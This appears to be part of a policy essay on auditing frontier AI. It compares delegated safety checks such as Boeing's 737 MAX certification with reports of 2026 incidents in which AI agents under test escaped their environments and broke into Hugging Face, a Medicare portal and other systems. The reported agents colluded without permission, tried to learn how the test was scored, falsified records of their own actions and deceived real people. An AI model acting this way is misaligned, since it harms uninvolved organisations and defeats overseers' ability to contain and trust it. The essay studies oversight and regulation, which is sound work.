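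The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. Repeated activations contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

Boeing's safety analysis failed in several places:

1. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within about four seconds. It therefore did not class the malfunction as catastrophic, a category in which FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause the accident.
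2. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the outcome catastrophic. A House committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA.
3. Boeing later gave MCAS the power to move the tailplane about four times as far. FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

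In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In a 2016 company survey of the Boeing employees who checked its work for the FAA, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation is reasonable because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the agency would need far more staff to repeat their work. Flying also became much safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on delegation. But the agency has to review the new and dangerous parts itself, which it can do only if the manufacturer identifies them. In 2020 Congress limited the FAA's power to delegate work on novel safety-critical features and gave the agency more control over who does the delegated work.

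### What carries over to frontier models

| Regime | Who chose and paid the checker | What the checker mainly relied on | How the faults came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | The employer, or the vendor that supplied the audit | Applicant data from employers or vendors | Academic studies and a state review |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform's documents and definitions | Outsiders who read the published reports |
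| FDA review of AI devices | The FDA, partly with industry fees | The manufacturer's studies | Recalls after sale |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | Documents and announced visits | Ruptures and a government inspection |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing's safety analysis | Two crashes |

In all of these regimes, the checker started from material that the company had selected. An auditor who assessed the laboratory claim from the developer's own study would be doing the same. The FAA had plenty of expertise, and EY and TÜV Rheinland were formally independent, but neither expertise nor formal independence alone solved the problem. An auditor could help most by obtaining some evidence that the developer did not prepare, such as server logs or a repeat of part of the study with new participants.

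Risk tiers make it easier to tell who needs an audit. Anyone can identify the platforms that need one from their user counts, whereas New York's researchers could not tell whether an employer without an audit had done anything wrong. Training compute could serve as a similar threshold for frontier models, but outsiders can estimate it only roughly unless the developer discloses it.

Frontier models change faster than aircraft and implants. An airline can fly the same certified design for decades. Recommendation algorithms are a closer comparison, and KPMG reported that it could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes TikTok made to its system during the audit period. Brundage and colleagues expect parts of a frontier audit's conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically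 when one of them no longer holds. For the laboratory claim, a new model version or a weaker filter would be an obvious reason for the finding to lapse.

Frontier safety also has no accepted measure. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) observes that AI auditing in general lacks the established tools and metrics of financial or healthcare audits. A measure would help, but New York's impact ratio shows that an exact number can be uninformative if half the applicants are missing from it. Boeing's four-second assumption is a similar warning, because it turned a question about how people behave into a figure that went unquestioned in the rest of the analysis. The developer's estimate of what novices can do with its model could have the same effect.

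The most worrying difference is how people discover mistakes. Ruptured implants and wrong diagnoses gave doctors repeated signs that something was wrong, and in aviation the first crash gave a warning before the second. There might be no such warning before a model's help with pathogens leads to disaster, so someone needs to check frontier auditors' work early. Brundage and colleagues recommend a public "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. New York's Comptroller did this kind of checking on a small scale when its staff reread audits that the city had already checked.

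## Case reports: how regulators handled the frontier AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nearly all the evidence about the agents' behaviour was in OpenAI's records, so the case tests which outsiders could get those records and check the company's account. Other developers and testers had similar breaches around the same time.

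### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

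The public learned about this in stages.

| Date | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | It had suffered an attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's models had carried out the attack during an evaluation |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure had continued after 13 July |
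| 26 August | OpenAI, in a 37-page report | OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, in a 91-page report | How the agents behaved and worked together |

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, about a week after the attack ended. A law requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them would therefore not have produced a report much sooner, though better monitoring might have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, since no outsider had the records to establish it.

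### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning. When they asked about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set.

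This was deeper access than most outside evaluators get. In that respect it resembled an AAL-2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, though an AAL-2 audit would last months and cover much more of the company. OpenAI also set firm limits:

- It chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.
- It excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure.
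- It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred.

In Redwood's summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they could not confirm its contents.

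A hospital that builds on OpenAI's models can therefore learn a lot from METR about what the agents did in July. But it has no independent assessment of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem, which is the safety claim that matters most to a customer.

The investigators also had unusual trouble with their evidence. Some agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries, though METR saw no sign that agents had altered the master copies. Pollution auditors don't face this problem, because emissions can't alter their own readings. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was also missing from their data.

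METR did not take a fee, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and it says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The risk of losing access gave METR a milder version of the problem faced by the auditors in Gujarat, who could lose a client's business.

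A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. The board investigates air crashes and publishes its own findings, whether or not the manufacturer likes them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants broader investigations, which would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first.

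The voluntary arrangement did have the advantage of speed. METR and Redwood arrived on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement and before the European Commission had any power to demand documents. A public investigator would also need to be able to start within days, because a developer may be changing the systems involved while trying to contain the damage.

### Breaches during other safety tests

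Anthropic announced on 30 July that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error at Irregular, a company that ran tests for Anthropic. The models had real internet access when they should have been in a simulation. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests went back to April, months before the announcement.

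The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Wright's (2026) summary of the institute's report in *AI Round-Up*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and the most serious targeted a real software project and deceived real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. AISI's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI published its report on 4 August.

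Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named further cases in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she spoke of agents escaping control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organisations, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Legislators who want more outside testing will have to deal with this problem. An evaluator that tests a model for dangerous hacking skills has to bring those skills out, often with the model's filters off. If the test environment leaks, the evaluator may harm a company that never agreed to take part. Biological laboratories already work under containment rules that become stricter as the pathogens become more dangerous, and tests of strong models probably need an equivalent. A basic standard for such tests could require the tester to:

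1. Prove that the isolation works before the first run, and again after any change to the software.
2. Have someone watch outgoing traffic who can stop the test at once.
3. Tell affected organisations and a public authority within a fixed time.
4. Agree in writing with the developer on who is responsible for each of these steps.

AISI's incident supports the second item most clearly, since monitoring apparently cut the unauthorised actions short, though it did not prevent them. The last item would have helped Anthropic and Irregular, because an error at one company led to break-ins by another company's models. California's rules for IVOs will at least allow an evaluator to be suspended for a cybersecurity lapse.

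Under stricter isolation, a model that can reach nothing outside its test environment may be more likely to recognise the test. Evaluators would probably have to build more realistic simulations, which are expensive.

### What American authorities did

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

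The FTC and Congress can both compel a company to produce documents, which METR and Redwood could not do, but neither is well suited to checking a frontier safety claim. The FTC could ask whether OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards, but it would have to connect an internal test to an unfair or deceptive business practice. Congress can question executives in public and publish what it finds, but a committee cannot order a developer to fix a model. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so Hawley, a Republican, will have less influence over subpoenas from January.

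Several states were also investigating by then, according to Virkkunen. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 may not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly involves death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. California also keeps these reports out of its public records, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

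### The AI Office's first requests

The European Commission knew about the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic before the public did. Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models.

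Accounts differ on when the office first used this power. A law-firm article on Mondaq says 29 August. Wright gives 24 August, as does *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement that Virkkunen published over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) mentions.

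The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". A company may lawfully ignore a "simple" request when the Office is supervising AI systems, but the Mondaq article explains that the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model.

One set of requests, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, the "more than 30" companies received this second set, and they had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. If that is correct, the widely reported figure does not show how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

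Virkkunen later told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). However, that commitment appears in the voluntary Code of Practice, not in Article 55 of the Act. The difference probably matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the whole code, but it would matter if the Commission wanted to demand the same of Meta, which refused to sign.

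#### Further questions in November

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, this time about the breaches. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and which models had caused them. According to a Commission spokesperson whom Uuk cites at second hand, the office also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

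Virkkunen said the Commission had to ask because the incident reports the companies had filed did not give it an overall picture, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

According to Virkkunen, the first round of requests asked general questions, and questions about the incidents followed in November. If she is right, the Commission waited about three and a half months after OpenAI's announcement to ask formal questions specifically about the Hugging Face breach. In October, however, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, said the first requests already concerned the two companies' summer incidents, and that the office had sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

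The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the AI Office had not yet used its power to test a model itself.

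#### Whether the AI Act covers an internal test

The Commission will have to show that the AI Act covers the breaches before it can penalise anyone for them. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. An internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Greenblatt estimates that roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover the incident.

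Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This would give the Commission a case against OpenAI, but the rule is awkward for auditing because an authority that gains jurisdiction only when containment fails cannot check the containment beforehand.

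The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing those models as well as selling them. On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic already had a duty to consider what their models might do in a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may adopt this reading and treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. It would still have to explain how a duty that applies to models on the market extends to a prototype that never reached the market, and a court may eventually have to decide the question.

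### Dialogue or enforcement

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission had already called technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said the AI Office could use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

Many researchers and campaigners wanted a firmer approach. Before the powers took effect, a group of them urged the Commission to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations involved, who expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. In November three other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to the European Council. They urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement,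 so that the Commission's requests would lead to the full range of measures, from testing models to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that the signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

There are reasons to favor dialogue over enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before it had the power to make them, and a company that expects a fine for every admission may admit less. METR had the same worry when it drafted its report. The AI Office is also small. An official told Soares that it had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget. Enforcement also carries political risk, since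 President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google under another digital law.

But a dialogue can only reveal what the company knows and is willing to share. The best evidence of this is that the Commission relied on private briefings and incident reports and still learned of some cases from newspapers. Written questions have the same weakness, because an official who asks how many incidents a company had will get only the number it noticed.

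The AI Office could combine the two approaches more easily than the argument suggests. It could keep its conversations confidential, so that developers go on reporting problems early, and separately have independent experts test a few models for systemic risk. The Act already allows this. Such a test would not be an accusation, and 38 safety staff could probably manage a few with outside help, given how much METR and Redwood did with three people.

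| Investigator | Power to demand records about the breach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood | None; OpenAI invited them | OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report |
| European Commission | Yes, since 2 August | Disputed authority over a model in testing |
| FTC | Yes, when investigating unfair or deceptive practices | Has to tie the breach to such a practice |
| Congress | Yes, by subpoena | Cannot order a developer to fix a model |
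| California, under SB 53 | The developer must report certain incidents | A breach without injuries may not qualify |

### A health portal in Australia

An OpenAI agent also broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the break-in months later, and the prime minister confirmed it in September.

Australia relies on existing laws and regulators, so it had no AI statute that required a developer to report such an event. Its privacy law requires many organisations to report serious breaches of personal data they hold, but a portal of statistics may hold none. The duty also falls on the organisation that suffers the breach, which cannot report a breach it has not noticed. A health regulator would have had the same difficulty, because only OpenAI had the agent's logs.

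A reporting duty on developers would have closed part of this gap, provided OpenAI itself had noticed the access. The duty would also have to require developers to report to the right country. The EU's experience suggests that this does not happen automatically, since the AI Office asked in November which incidents had taken place in Europe.

### Grok and the ban on sexualised images

The Commission handled an earlier case under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X over Grok, xAI's chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform.

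The AI Act offered little help at the time because the AI Office could not yet enforce the model rules and the list of banned practices did not include systems that make such images. Legislators added these systems to the list in the July amendments, and the ban took effect on 2 December, about ten months after the investigation opened.

The Commission had two advantages here that it lacked in the Hugging Face case. X was already a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, so nobody had to argue about whether the law applied. The harm was also visible. Anyone could look at the images on X or ask Grok for one, so a regulator did not need the developer's permission to test a claim that the safeguards worked. Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's test this way because they had neither the internal prototype nor the test environment.

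The Grok case shows how an existing law can cover a new kind of harm before legislators write a specific rule. The Commission could act because the model was part of a product it already supervised. If xAI had offered the same image generator only through its own app, with too few users to qualify as a very large platform, the Commission could not have used the same powers.

### Limits of single cases

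These incidents do not show which of the two designs works better. The EU had a law with tiers and specific duties for frontier models, yet it still relied on companies' briefings and the press. Australia relied on existing regulators and found out months late. But the Hugging Face breach happened three weeks before the AI Office had any enforcement powers, so the Commission's ignorance in July is not evidence of how those powers work. Its slow progress afterwards might be due to the law, a small staff in its first months, or political caution, and one case is not enough to tell which.

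The authorities also did not work independently of one another. The Commission could read METR's report before it wrote its November questions. OpenAI may have published more in August because it expected regulators to ask, though nobody can observe what it would have disclosed without the AI Act. A country with no AI law would have benefited from both METR's report and OpenAI's disclosures.

These incidents were mostly breaches of computer systems, whose victims could notice the intrusion and complain. A false laboratory claim might leave no such trace. If a model helped a novice grow a pathogen, no other company's security team would see it happen. Touzet made a related point to Soares, warning that regulators should not neglect biological risks just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

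The public cases are also a biased sample. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI appear often here partly because they looked for problems and published what they found. A developer with no reported incidents may have better containment, or may not have checked its logs.
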